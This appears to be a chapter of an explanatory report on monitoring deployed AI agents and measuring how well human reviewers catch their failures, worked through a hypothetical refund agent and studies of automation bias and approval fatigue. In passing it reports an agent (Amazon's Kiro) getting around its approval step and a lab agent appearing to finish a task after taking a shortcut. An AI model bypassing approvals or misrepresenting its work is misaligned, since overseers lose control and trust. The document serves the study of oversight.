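The requests look the same, and the agent gives the same answers with the same confidence, so the estimate stays at 3%. D3M would also miss the change, because its variants would disagree no more than before. No method that relies only on inputs and outputs can detect the change, because both stay the same.

The retailer needs to know which answers are right under the new policy. Experts who apply that policy would expect to find about 42 failures in a sample of 400, far above either chart's alarm level. Clerks who correct the agent's decisions may also reveal the problem, but only if they know about the new policy. The easiest safeguard is to require a check of the agent whenever the refund rules change.

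### How many hospitals monitor their systems

The best evidence on how many organisations monitor predictive AI comes from a survey of US hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their patient records in 2024. Among 1,587 such hospitals, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some models after putting them into use, and 58% had done so for all or most of them. Another 18% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% that reported no such checks.

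These figures probably overstate how many hospitals watch for decline. The question covered "evaluation or monitoring", so a hospital that checked a model once after launch could be counted. The answers are self-reported, usually by the chief information officer, and only 51% of hospitals responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the results for hospital size and other characteristics, but hospitals that care more about monitoring may still have been more likely to respond.

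*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same survey and reported that 58.1% of hospitals carried out monitoring. This matches Chang and colleagues' figure for hospitals that monitored all or most of their models, so the other 42% may include hospitals that monitored only some. The paper also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A hospital that does not know who supplied a model may have trouble finding out when the supplier changes it.

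Hospitals also cannot rely on clinicians to notice poor performance during their normal work. In its discussion of the first Epic sepsis model, *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from them how well the scores work across a population.

Even regular measurements can be hard to interpret. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic system that researchers followed for 19 weeks after deployment. Its AUROC was about 0.70 overall but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across four periods. If each period included only a few infected patients, chance could explain much of that variation. The system was only moderately accurate, so even a stable AUROC would not have been reassuring.

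### NIST's account of the obstacles

Rao and colleagues wrote *NIST AI 800-4*, a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on why monitoring is difficult. They drew on 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees. They sorted monitoring into six categories, shown here with invented examples for the refund agent:

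| Category | What it examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of refunds that are wrong |
| Operational | Whether the service remains consistent | Timeouts in the order database |
| Human factors | Whether people can understand it and its outputs are good | Customers who do not understand a refusal |
| Security | Whether it resists attacks and misuse | Attempts to trick it into paying |
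| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and other rules | Refusals that break consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it benefits people more widely | Customers who stop claiming money they are owed |

For functionality, monitoring mainly lacks ways to compare models systematically and to set baselines and alarm thresholds. The barriers include the difficulty of detecting drift, obtaining reliable labels and tracking performance over long periods. Problems shared across the categories include a lack of trusted guidelines, poor sharing of information about incidents, high costs and a shortage of qualified staff. Monitoring can also threaten users' privacy, and privacy rules can limit investigations, as Anthropic's engineers found.

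Rao and colleagues document these problems but do not test solutions, and they describe validated methods as "nascent". *New Report*, a short summary from NIST, likewise names documenting challenges as the primary contribution. The list of categories can help the retailer notice that it monitors wrong payments but not, say, incomprehensible refusals. The list does not specify which chart to use or how often to check, and the right frequency is one of the report's open questions. The literature review included only papers released by June 2025, so it predates both of Anthropic's accounts.

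### When the system changes the evidence

A system's actions can alter the data that evaluators use to judge it. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors respond early and prevent 8 of those cases. The hospital's records then show sepsis in only 12 of the 100 patients, so successful treatment makes the model appear less accurate. If the hospital retrains the model on those records, it may learn to give similar patients lower risk scores.

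A fall in the refund agent's failure rate could be equally misleading. Suppose the agent wrongly decides 150 of 1,000 damaged-goods claims and 150 of the other 9,000 requests, a failure rate of 3.0%. If half of the customers with damaged goods hear that claiming is pointless and stop asking, the agent will make about 225 mistakes on 9,500 requests. Its failure rate will fall to 2.4%, though it handles claims no better than before and more customers go without money they are owed.

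The retailer could notice this by tracking claims per 1,000 orders as well as the failure rate. It could also survey a random sample of buyers, including those who never asked for a refund. For sepsis, withholding alerts at random would give a clearer comparison but could harm patients. A hospital can instead run the model before launch without showing staff its alerts, so that they cannot influence treatment. Those results will become less relevant as patients and practice change.

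Acting on what monitoring finds can create the same problem. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and interventions affects the monitoring of drift. Suppose the retailer finds the foreign-currency problem and sends all such refunds to clerks. The agent's failure rate on its remaining work falls to 1.6%. If the retailer keeps the old limit of 5.6%, that rate could triple to 4.8% and trigger an alarm in only about one month in five. The retailer therefore has to calculate a new baseline and limit whenever it changes which refunds the agent handles.

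## Measuring whether human reviewers catch the failures

A clerk who reviews the agent's refunds makes a difference only by noticing the wrong ones. Suppose the retailer has clerks look at all 10,000 decisions before any money moves. The *catch rate* is the share of the agent's failures that the clerks detect and correct. The *residual failure rate* is the share of all cases still wrong after review. For reviewed cases,

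residual failure rate = failure rate × (1 − catch rate)

With a failure rate of 3% and a catch rate of 60%, the residual rate is 1.2%. The clerks correct 180 of the 300 wrong refunds, and 120 remain. The formula holds only if every failure reaches a reviewer, which did not happen when Amazon's Kiro agent got around its approval step. A failure also remains if a clerk notices that a foreign-currency refund is wrong but replaces it with another wrong amount.

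Clerks also overrule some decisions that were right. If *f* is the failure rate, *c* the catch rate and *w* the share of correct decisions that clerks wrongly overrule, then

residual failure rate = *f* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*) × *w*

| Correct decisions wrongly overruled | Missed failures | New errors | Wrong refunds after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 1% | 120 | 97 | 217 |
| 2% | 120 | 194 | 314 |

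In the last row, there are more wrong refunds after the clerks' review than before it. The clerks introduce as many errors as they fix when *w* is about 1.9%, because 1.9% of the 9,700 correct decisions is roughly 180, the number of failures they fix. The retailer might still want the review if the clerks stop payments to the wrong customer and their own errors are cheap to reverse.

An average catch rate can also hide a type of failure that reviewers often miss. About half of the 300 failures involve foreign currency. If clerks catch only 30% of these and 90% of the rest, their overall catch rate is 60%, but 105 of the 120 failures they miss involve foreign currency.

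### Planting errors

The retailer cannot calculate the catch rate from its review records, because a missed failure looks the same there as a correct approval. Airport security has the same problem, since nobody searches every bag that a screener has cleared. Airports therefore use software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags during ordinary shifts. The software keeps a record of which images it has altered, so it can count how many the screener reports.

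The retailer can test its clerks with wrong refunds that its experts found in earlier months. It changes the names and dates, puts the cases into the clerks' queue, and blocks the payment whatever the clerk decides. If the clerks catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. The experts would have to recheck about 3,300 refunds to find 100 natural failures.

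The result applies only to the kinds of error that somebody planted. Invented errors, such as a $4,000 refund for a $40 shirt, are often too obvious. Past failures are more realistic, but the retailer can plant only the kinds its experts have already found. Clerks should know that the queue contains test cases, because secret tests would damage trust, but they shouldn't know which cases are tests.

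Planting errors also changes how often clerks encounter them. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. A clerk who reviews 100 refunds a day gets about three wrong ones. If the agent's failure rate falls to 0.3%, the clerk gets one about every three days and has less reason to open the order record.

In that case, 100 planted errors would raise the share of wrong refunds in the queue from 0.3% to about 1.3%. The clerks would probably be more alert than usual, so the measured catch rate would be too high for a month without planted errors. The retailer can plant a few errors each month and pool the results over several months. Or it can keep planting errors permanently, so that the extra alertness becomes part of the normal process.

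The clerks' catch rate can therefore change when the agent improves, so the retailer has to measure it again. Suppose the failure rate falls from 3% to 1% and the catch rate drops from 60% to 30%. The rate of failures that get past the clerks then falls from 1.2% to 0.7%, whereas the old catch rate would predict 0.4%.

### Blind second review

Another method uses failures that occur naturally. Experts decide a random sample of reviewed refunds without seeing the agent's or the clerk's decision, because knowing that a clerk approved a refund could make them more likely to agree. A sample of 400 would contain about 12 agent failures. If the clerks had corrected 7 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 58%, but the exact interval would run from 28% to 85%.

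The experts can get a better estimate by checking overruled and approved decisions separately. Suppose the clerks overrule the agent 277 times in a month and approve the other 9,723 decisions. The experts recheck all 277 and find that the clerks were right in 180 cases and wrong in 97. They also check 400 random approvals and find 5 wrong refunds, which implies about 122 missed failures among all 9,723. The estimated catch rate is 180 / (180 + 122), or about 60%.

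Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the approvals. Finding five failures in 400 approvals is compatible with about 40 to 280 missed failures overall, which puts the catch rate between 39% and 82%. If the experts checked 1,600 approvals and found 20 failures, the range would narrow to about 49% to 71%. A retailer that rechecked only the overruled decisions would learn how often its clerks are wrong to intervene, but not how many failures they miss.

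### Taking the suggestion away

Neither method shows whether the agent's suggestion itself makes clerks miss errors. To find out, the retailer can randomly hide the agent's decision in some cases, so that the clerk decides from the customer's message and the records alone. Suppose the results look like this:

| | Clerk decides alone | Clerk sees the agent's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the agent is wrong | 80% | 60% |
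| Correct when the agent is right | 90% | 99% |
| Correct overall | 89.7% | 97.8% |

The clerks' catch rate on the agent's failures is 20 percentage points lower when they see its suggestion. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. The suggestion still improves their work overall because the agent is usually right. The retailer needs both rows because overall accuracy can rise while the catch rate falls.

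### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which users click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large planted-error test of whether human reviewers catch failures. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

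Only 143 testers refused the dangerous command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who got through many prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

Anthropic ran the same commands through its automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed 6 that the testers had stopped. Adding the testers' decisions would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%, a gain of less than one percentage point. The published comparison doesn't include the number of harmless commands the check would have blocked, which is the equivalent of *w* in the refund formula.

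These are Anthropic's own figures, published to support a product decision. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a deleted file. Developers at work might be more careful, although a real dangerous command may also be harder to recognise than a planted one. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approvals do not lead to safe behaviour. He also points out that the automated check let 11% of the commands through, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to attacks.

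Anthropic's usage data don't fit the test as well. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company reads as a sign that many approve by reflex. A high approval rate alone can't show this, because a perfect clerk would also approve 97% of the refund agent's decisions if 3% were wrong. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which is more informative. Some of those rejections will be changes of mind rather than corrected errors. Still, people seem to engage more with one meaningful decision than with a long series of small ones.

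### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Medical studies have measured automation bias in people with much more training for the task. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

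| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect a catch rate. Even the most experienced group corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how the same readers would have rated those 12 mammograms unaided. It also did not use a real AI product, and in practice users might soon stop trusting a system that was wrong on 30% of cases.

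A randomised trial tested physicians who had received AI training and could choose whether to consult a language model. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, one group received error-free recommendations and the other received some erroneous ones. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists ChatGPT-4o as the model and May to July 2025 as the planned dates. According to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic performance and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower. The gap was 18.3 points for the diagnosis that physicians ranked first.

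Both groups in the trial had AI advice, so the drop that the newsletter attributes to "AI exposure" measures the effect of wrong advice, not of using AI. The trial can't show whether these physicians would have done better without AI, but it does show that training and the freedom to ignore the model did not fully protect them from wrong advice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study that compared the accuracy of 223 health professionals with and without AI advice. Wrong advice made them less accurate than they were alone. Correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as likely, though this figure presumably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

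Some evidence from real clinics points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, tested whether doctors had simply adopted a chatbot's assessments. It reports that a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's help from those of doctors who had not. The two sets of notes also did not differ significantly in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans.

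This is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the analysis did not separate out the cases where the chatbot was wrong, so it does not measure how often doctors caught its errors. If the chatbot's answers usually matched what doctors would have written anyway, their notes would look alike even if they missed most of its rare errors.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Many more experiments measure overall performance than catch rates. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 studies, comparing people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combinations scored about 0.23 standard deviations lower (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Working together brought gains when the people were better than the AI alone and losses when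 the AI was better.

Most of those studies predate generative AI. The same researchers have since built an automated successor, in which AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new:

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI against human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
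| Human with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually do better with AI than without it, but the combination does worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The results vary widely between experiments, and they combine measures of accuracy, speed and creative quality. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, which they call a sanity check.

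The negative figure shows that adding a person to a good system can lower its accuracy. The refund table showed how this happens when clerks overrule 2% of correct decisions. But the retailer can't convert −0.35 into a number of refunds, because the typical experiment doesn't resemble a clerk checking an agent that is right 97% of the time. The retailer has to compare the agent alone, the clerks alone and the two together on the same cases.

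Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people alone when the AI explained its answers, which seems to conflict with the medical evidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. These findings can both be true, because an explanation that persuades people to follow the AI more often will raise their average score if the AI is usually right, but they will catch fewer of its errors. The 2026 analysis is also exploratory on this point, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

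### Skill after routine use

Automation bias affects a decision in the moment. Over time, reviewers may also lose the skill they need to judge a case at all. The best-known recent evidence comes from a 2025 paper on colonoscopy by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer.

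One study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection tool and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5).

The design cannot establish that AI use caused the decline. The researchers compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used the tool, so a change in patients or workload could explain some or all of the difference. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. The study measured how well doctors found adenomas without AI, which is a related but different skill from catching the AI's mistakes.

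The refund clerks could lose skill in a similar way if they spend a year approving the agent's decisions and rarely work through the policy themselves. The retailer can watch for this by hiding the agent's decision on, say, 50 random refunds per clerk each month. If a clerk's accuracy on these refunds falls while the mix of cases stays the same, the clerk may be losing skill. These cases also give the clerk practice and let the retailer compare the clerk's accuracy with and without the agent's suggestion.

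### How organisations supervise their agents

Most organisations rely on people to check their agents, but little published evidence shows how well those people do it. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of surveyed systems relied on people for evaluation, but did not measure what share of outputs those people checked or how many failures they caught.

The same survey found that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. At one company interviewed, an agent recommends a repair to a live system and an engineer carries it out. Short runs should help reviewers by giving them less to follow. But the data are from April to November 2025, and agents have since become able to work for much longer.

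At software companies, an AI agent's output can grow faster than the number of reviewers. Programmers submit changes as *pull requests*, which colleagues review before the changes join the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked staff to double their output with AI.

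Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning at least one written comment, fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to about 84%.

Reviewers' work also increased, which these percentages don't show. If 100 pull requests became 310, substantive reviews rose from about 39 to 65, but pull requests that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

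Some of this reflects company policy rather than fatigue, because late in the period the company deliberately sent some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that reversals miss many defects and long-term problems. A planted-error test would have shown whether reviewers who approved changes silently were still catching errors. The study also covers only one company, which had generous AI budgets.

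Other data also show a rise in workload, but a less uniform fall in review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 developers, and 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) linked the extra load to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The human review rate for pull requests without detectable AI use stayed at about 80%. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared once the data were weighted by contributor. For people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate was below 30%. It had been only about 50% for the same people before they had agents,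 so the agents can account for only part of their low review rate.

The retailer should therefore measure its catch rate at the pace it expects clerks to keep. If a clerk has five minutes per refund during the test but two minutes in a busy December, the catch rate in December may be far lower than the test result.

### Approving or intervening

If people judge approval prompts poorly when the prompts are frequent, they might supervise better by letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) presents company data suggesting that users shift toward this approach as they gain experience. Newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns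 (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign of "active monitoring", in which experienced users still oversee the AI but have shifted that oversight to the moments that matter. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers because the rise in interventions is large in relative terms but small in absolute terms.

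The increase may also be partly because users who have switched off approval prompts can stop the agent only by interrupting it, while users who approve every step can refuse a prompt instead. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with failures. When Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

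In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about long experience, arguing that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Users must pursue their own goal, judge each action as an expert would, and keep track of a plan that changes faster than they can read. To cope, users take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also have fewer chances to do the work themselves, so they lose the knowledge they would need to take over.

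The argument extends what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is less prepared when the system fails. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses and clearer displays, and employers to rotate reviewers and preserve their skills. Their position paper assembles evidence from many fields, much of it not about agents. This evidence makes the decline plausible but does not measure its size among people who supervise agents.

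Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, put more weight on what users can see and do. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, they list four conditions for effective oversight: knowing the system's abilities and limits, observing its actions, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time. Being able to pause a system is of little use to someone who can't tell when to do it. In the laboratory, an agent could appear to finish a task when closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or misaligned the data.

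They also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent. This does not necessarily mean more failures in total, as the earlier calculation showed, but the remaining errors may be the ones nobody was looking for. Samir Passi co-wrote both critiques, so they are not fully independent.

Anthropic and the critics both reject approval of every action as the standard for good oversight, and Anthropic's own test with 1,053 people supports the critics' account of approval fatigue. They disagree about whether experienced users who stop approving each action still notice failures in time. The interruption rate can't settle this because it doesn't show whether users interrupted the turns that went wrong. If an agent goes wrong in 10 of 100 turns and the user interrupts 9 turns, the user may have stopped anywhere from zero to nine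 failures.

To decide between them, researchers would need the catch rate for new and experienced users on the same tasks with the same agent. They could randomly assign users either to approve each step or to monitor and interrupt, plant realistic errors in both groups' tasks, and record whether users stopped each error before it became irreversible. Experts would also need to review a random sample of the turns that nobody interrupted, since the missed failures are in those turns.

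Anthropic's interpretation would gain strong support if experienced monitors caught at least as many serious errors as step-by-step approvers. If their catch rate and unaided skill both fell over months of use, the critics would be right about the harm of long exposure. Following the same people over time matters because users who reach 750 sessions may have been more skilled or more trusting from the start.

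Some of the access such a study needs already exists. For Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, the company let groups at Stanford and Oxford, as well as METR, analyse about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 with their own research questions. Usage records like these can show when people interrupted an agent, but someone would still have to plant errors or label the uninterrupted work to find out what reviewers missed.

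## Deciding which cases and actions need a human

Once the retailer knows how often its agent fails in each slice and how many failures its clerks catch, it can work out which refunds are worth a clerk's time. Suppose a wrong refund costs $100 on average, clerks catch 60% of the failures they see, and each review costs $2 in wages. A review pays for itself if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent got the refund wrong, *c* is the catch rate, *L* is the loss from a failure that nobody corrects, and *r* is the cost of one review. The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. Dividing both sides by *c* × *L* gives the failure rate above which clerks should review:

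*p* > *r* / (*c* × *L*) = 2 / (0.6 × 100) ≈ 3.3%

The agent gets 30% of foreign-currency refunds wrong, so reviewing one prevents an average loss of $18 for $2. It gets 1.6% of the other refunds wrong, and reviewing one of those prevents a loss of about $1 for the same $2. Over a month, the options compare like this:

| What clerks review | Reviews | Cost | Loss prevented | Wrong refunds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
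| Nothing | 0 | $0 | $0 | 300 |
| All refunds | 10,000 | $20,000 | $18,000 | 120 |
| Foreign currency only | 500 | $1,000 | $9,000 | 210 |

Reviewing everything loses $2,000 a month, while reviewing only the foreign-currency refunds gains $8,000. The overall failure rate of 3% is below the threshold, so if the retailer had applied the rule to that rate, it would have reviewed nothing and missed the gain.

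The threshold falls as the loss rises. For refunds where a failure costs $5,000, it is 2 / (0.6 × 5,000), or about 0.067%. The agent fails far more often than that in both groups, so clerks should review every refund of this size.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often trace this idea to work by Chow in 1970, which weighed the penalty for a wrong classification against the penalty for declining to classify. The catch rate matters here because a clerk who is sent a refund may still make the wrong decision.

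### How much the inputs can change the answer

The evidence for reviewing foreign-currency refunds is strong, since even the lower end of the 95% interval puts their failure rate at 24%, seven times the threshold. It is less certain that home-currency refunds can go unreviewed, because their interval reaches about 3.4%, just above the threshold. The retailer should check more of them before making a final decision.

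The 1.6% is also an average. In the stratified sample, the agent got 12% of refunds above $300 wrong. Even if each failure cost only $100, reviewing one of these refunds would cost $2 and prevent an average loss of $7.20, so clerks should review all of them, whatever the currency.

The catch rate can differ between slices too. If clerks catch only 30% of foreign-currency failures, the threshold for that slice doubles to 6.7%. Review is still worthwhile, but it prevents a loss of $4,500 a month, half of what the table shows. The money might be better spent on fixing the exchange-rate lookup. But if clerks review only foreign-currency refunds, nearly one in three of the refunds they see will be wrong, compared with one in 33 when they review everything. The prevalence effect may therefore raise their catch rate.

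Clerks also overrule some correct decisions, which adds a cost to the right side:

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *M*

Here *w* is the share of correct decisions that clerks wrongly overrule, and *M* is the cost of each such mistake. If *w* is 1% and *M* is $100, reviewing all 10,000 refunds creates 97 new errors that cost $9,700. This raises the loss from reviewing everything from $2,000 to $11,700 a month. Reviewing only the foreign-currency refunds adds just about $350 in such errors.

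### Where expected cost is the wrong rule

The rule averages losses over many cases. This works for $100 refunds, because the retailer makes thousands of them and a few bad ones do little damage, but not for a loss the organisation cannot recover from, since later savings cannot make up for it.

Irreversible harm also makes measurement harder. The larger the loss, the lower the failure rate must be to justify skipping review, and the more checks are needed to show that the agent achieves that rate. By the rule of three, the retailer would need about 4,500 checks without a failure to be confident that the rate for $5,000 refunds is below 0.067%. If a single failure cost $1 million, the threshold would be about 1 in 300,000, and the retailer would need about 900,000 checks without a failure. Without that many checks, it could not calculate whether review was worthwhile, so it would have to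 require review anyway.

The retailer's own costs are a bad basis for deciding what to review when failures harm other people. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses a customer $100. The retailer keeps the money and may lose nothing unless the customer complains. *L* is then close to zero, so under the rule the retailer would never review refusals. The retailer can correct this by counting the customer's loss in *L*, but adding up losses still allows savings for everyone else to offset one customer's loss. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, and the customer who bears the loss usually has no say.

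Some people also have a legal right to a human decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so having an employee sign off on each score doesn't necessarily exempt the lender. Refusing a loan can be significant enough for the rule to apply, but refusing a $40 refund probably isn't.

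### Risk-coverage curves

Besides using slices, a team can choose cases for review by scoring each one for how likely the system is to be wrong and sending the highest-scoring cases to a person. Researchers call this *selective prediction*. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines its two main quantities: *coverage*, the share of cases the system completes without human review, and *selective risk*, the average loss on those cases. If each failure counts as 1 and each success as 0, selective risk is the failure rate among unreviewed cases.

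To draw a *risk-coverage curve*, evaluators rank cases from the least to the most doubtful. They then calculate the failure rate among the least doubtful 10%, 20% and so on, up to 100%. The retailer can use the curve to find how many refunds the agent can complete alone at a failure rate the retailer accepts.

The curve depends on whether the score gives failures a different value from successes, which is the discrimination measured in the earlier reliability tests. For the refund agent, three scores would give these failure rates among refunds that no clerk reviews:

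| Coverage | Perfect score | Foreign currency counts as doubtful | Useless score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 0% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 95% | 0% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 0% | 1.6% | 3.0% |

A perfect score would let the retailer send clerks exactly the 300 wrong refunds. If the score were useless, the retailer could send them half of all refunds without changing the failure rate among the rest. The currency column is between these extremes. Using it to choose the first 5% of refunds for review gives a large improvement, but reviewing more gives no further improvement because the column doesn't help identify which of the remaining refunds are wrong.

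The agent's confidence is no lower for foreign-currency refunds, so confidence alone would not be enough to identify them. A simple rule based on the order record works better. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, most agents' confidence was also a poor guide to which airline tasks to skip.

A better confidence score can let the same model answer many more questions at a given error rate. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen-7B, on school science questions. It compared a score based on the average log-likelihood of an answer with one based on the model's check of its own answer. When the model answered the 80% of questions with the highest confidence scores, the self-check reduced the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1%. The share of questions the model could answer while keeping errors to 10% rose from 0.9% to 46.3%.

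The same self-check was much less useful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It reduced the error rate at 80% coverage from 44.4% to 39.5%, but summing the log-likelihoods gave 37.5%. According to the paper, such a check can do harm if it gives wrong answers higher confidence than right ones. The retailer therefore has to draw the curve from its own refunds, labeled by its own experts.

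A risk-coverage curve leaves out what happens to the cases a person reviews. At 95% coverage, clerks review the 150 wrong foreign-currency refunds but fail to catch 60 of them. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to qualify business agents for deployment, treats human review as part of the policy under test and evaluates the agent and its reviewers together on reliability, oversight and cost. This is the right comparison for the retailer, because a wrong refund affects the customer the same way whether the agent or the clerk handled it last.

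### Learning to defer

The agent's uncertainty score does not show whether a clerk would do better. Suppose the agent gets 20% of damaged-goods claims with blurred photos wrong, while clerks get 25% of the same claims wrong. Sending these claims to clerks would increase failures. For orders that arrived in several parcels, the agent might get 5% wrong and clerks 1%. Clerks should handle those orders, even though the agent fails on them less often than on claims with blurred photos.

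*Learning to defer* is a family of methods that account for both error rates. According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), in the founding work, Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained a predictor together with a rule for when to hand a case to an expert. Later methods add the rule to an already fixed model. The retailer would probably need a later method because it buys its language model from a supplier.

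Handing a case over also differs from having someone review the agent's decision. In the invented test from the previous section, clerks who saw the agent's decision were right on 60% of the cases the agent got wrong and 99% of those it got right. Clerks who decided alone were right on 80% and 90%. If those figures also held for foreign-currency refunds, where the agent's failure rate is 30%, clerks would be right 87.3% of the time with the agent's decision and 87.0% without it. The two methods are equally accurate at a failure rate of about 31%. Above that rate, the retailer should have clerks decide from the records without seeing the agent's decision, if they have the extra time.

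To learn such a rule, the system needs examples of experts' decisions, which can be hard to collect in live use. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* considers a system that gets feedback late, and only on the cases it has handed to an expert. If the refund agent hands over only foreign-currency orders, it gets no evidence when it starts to fail on another slice of orders. The retailer's monthly random sample provides that evidence.

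### MASAI

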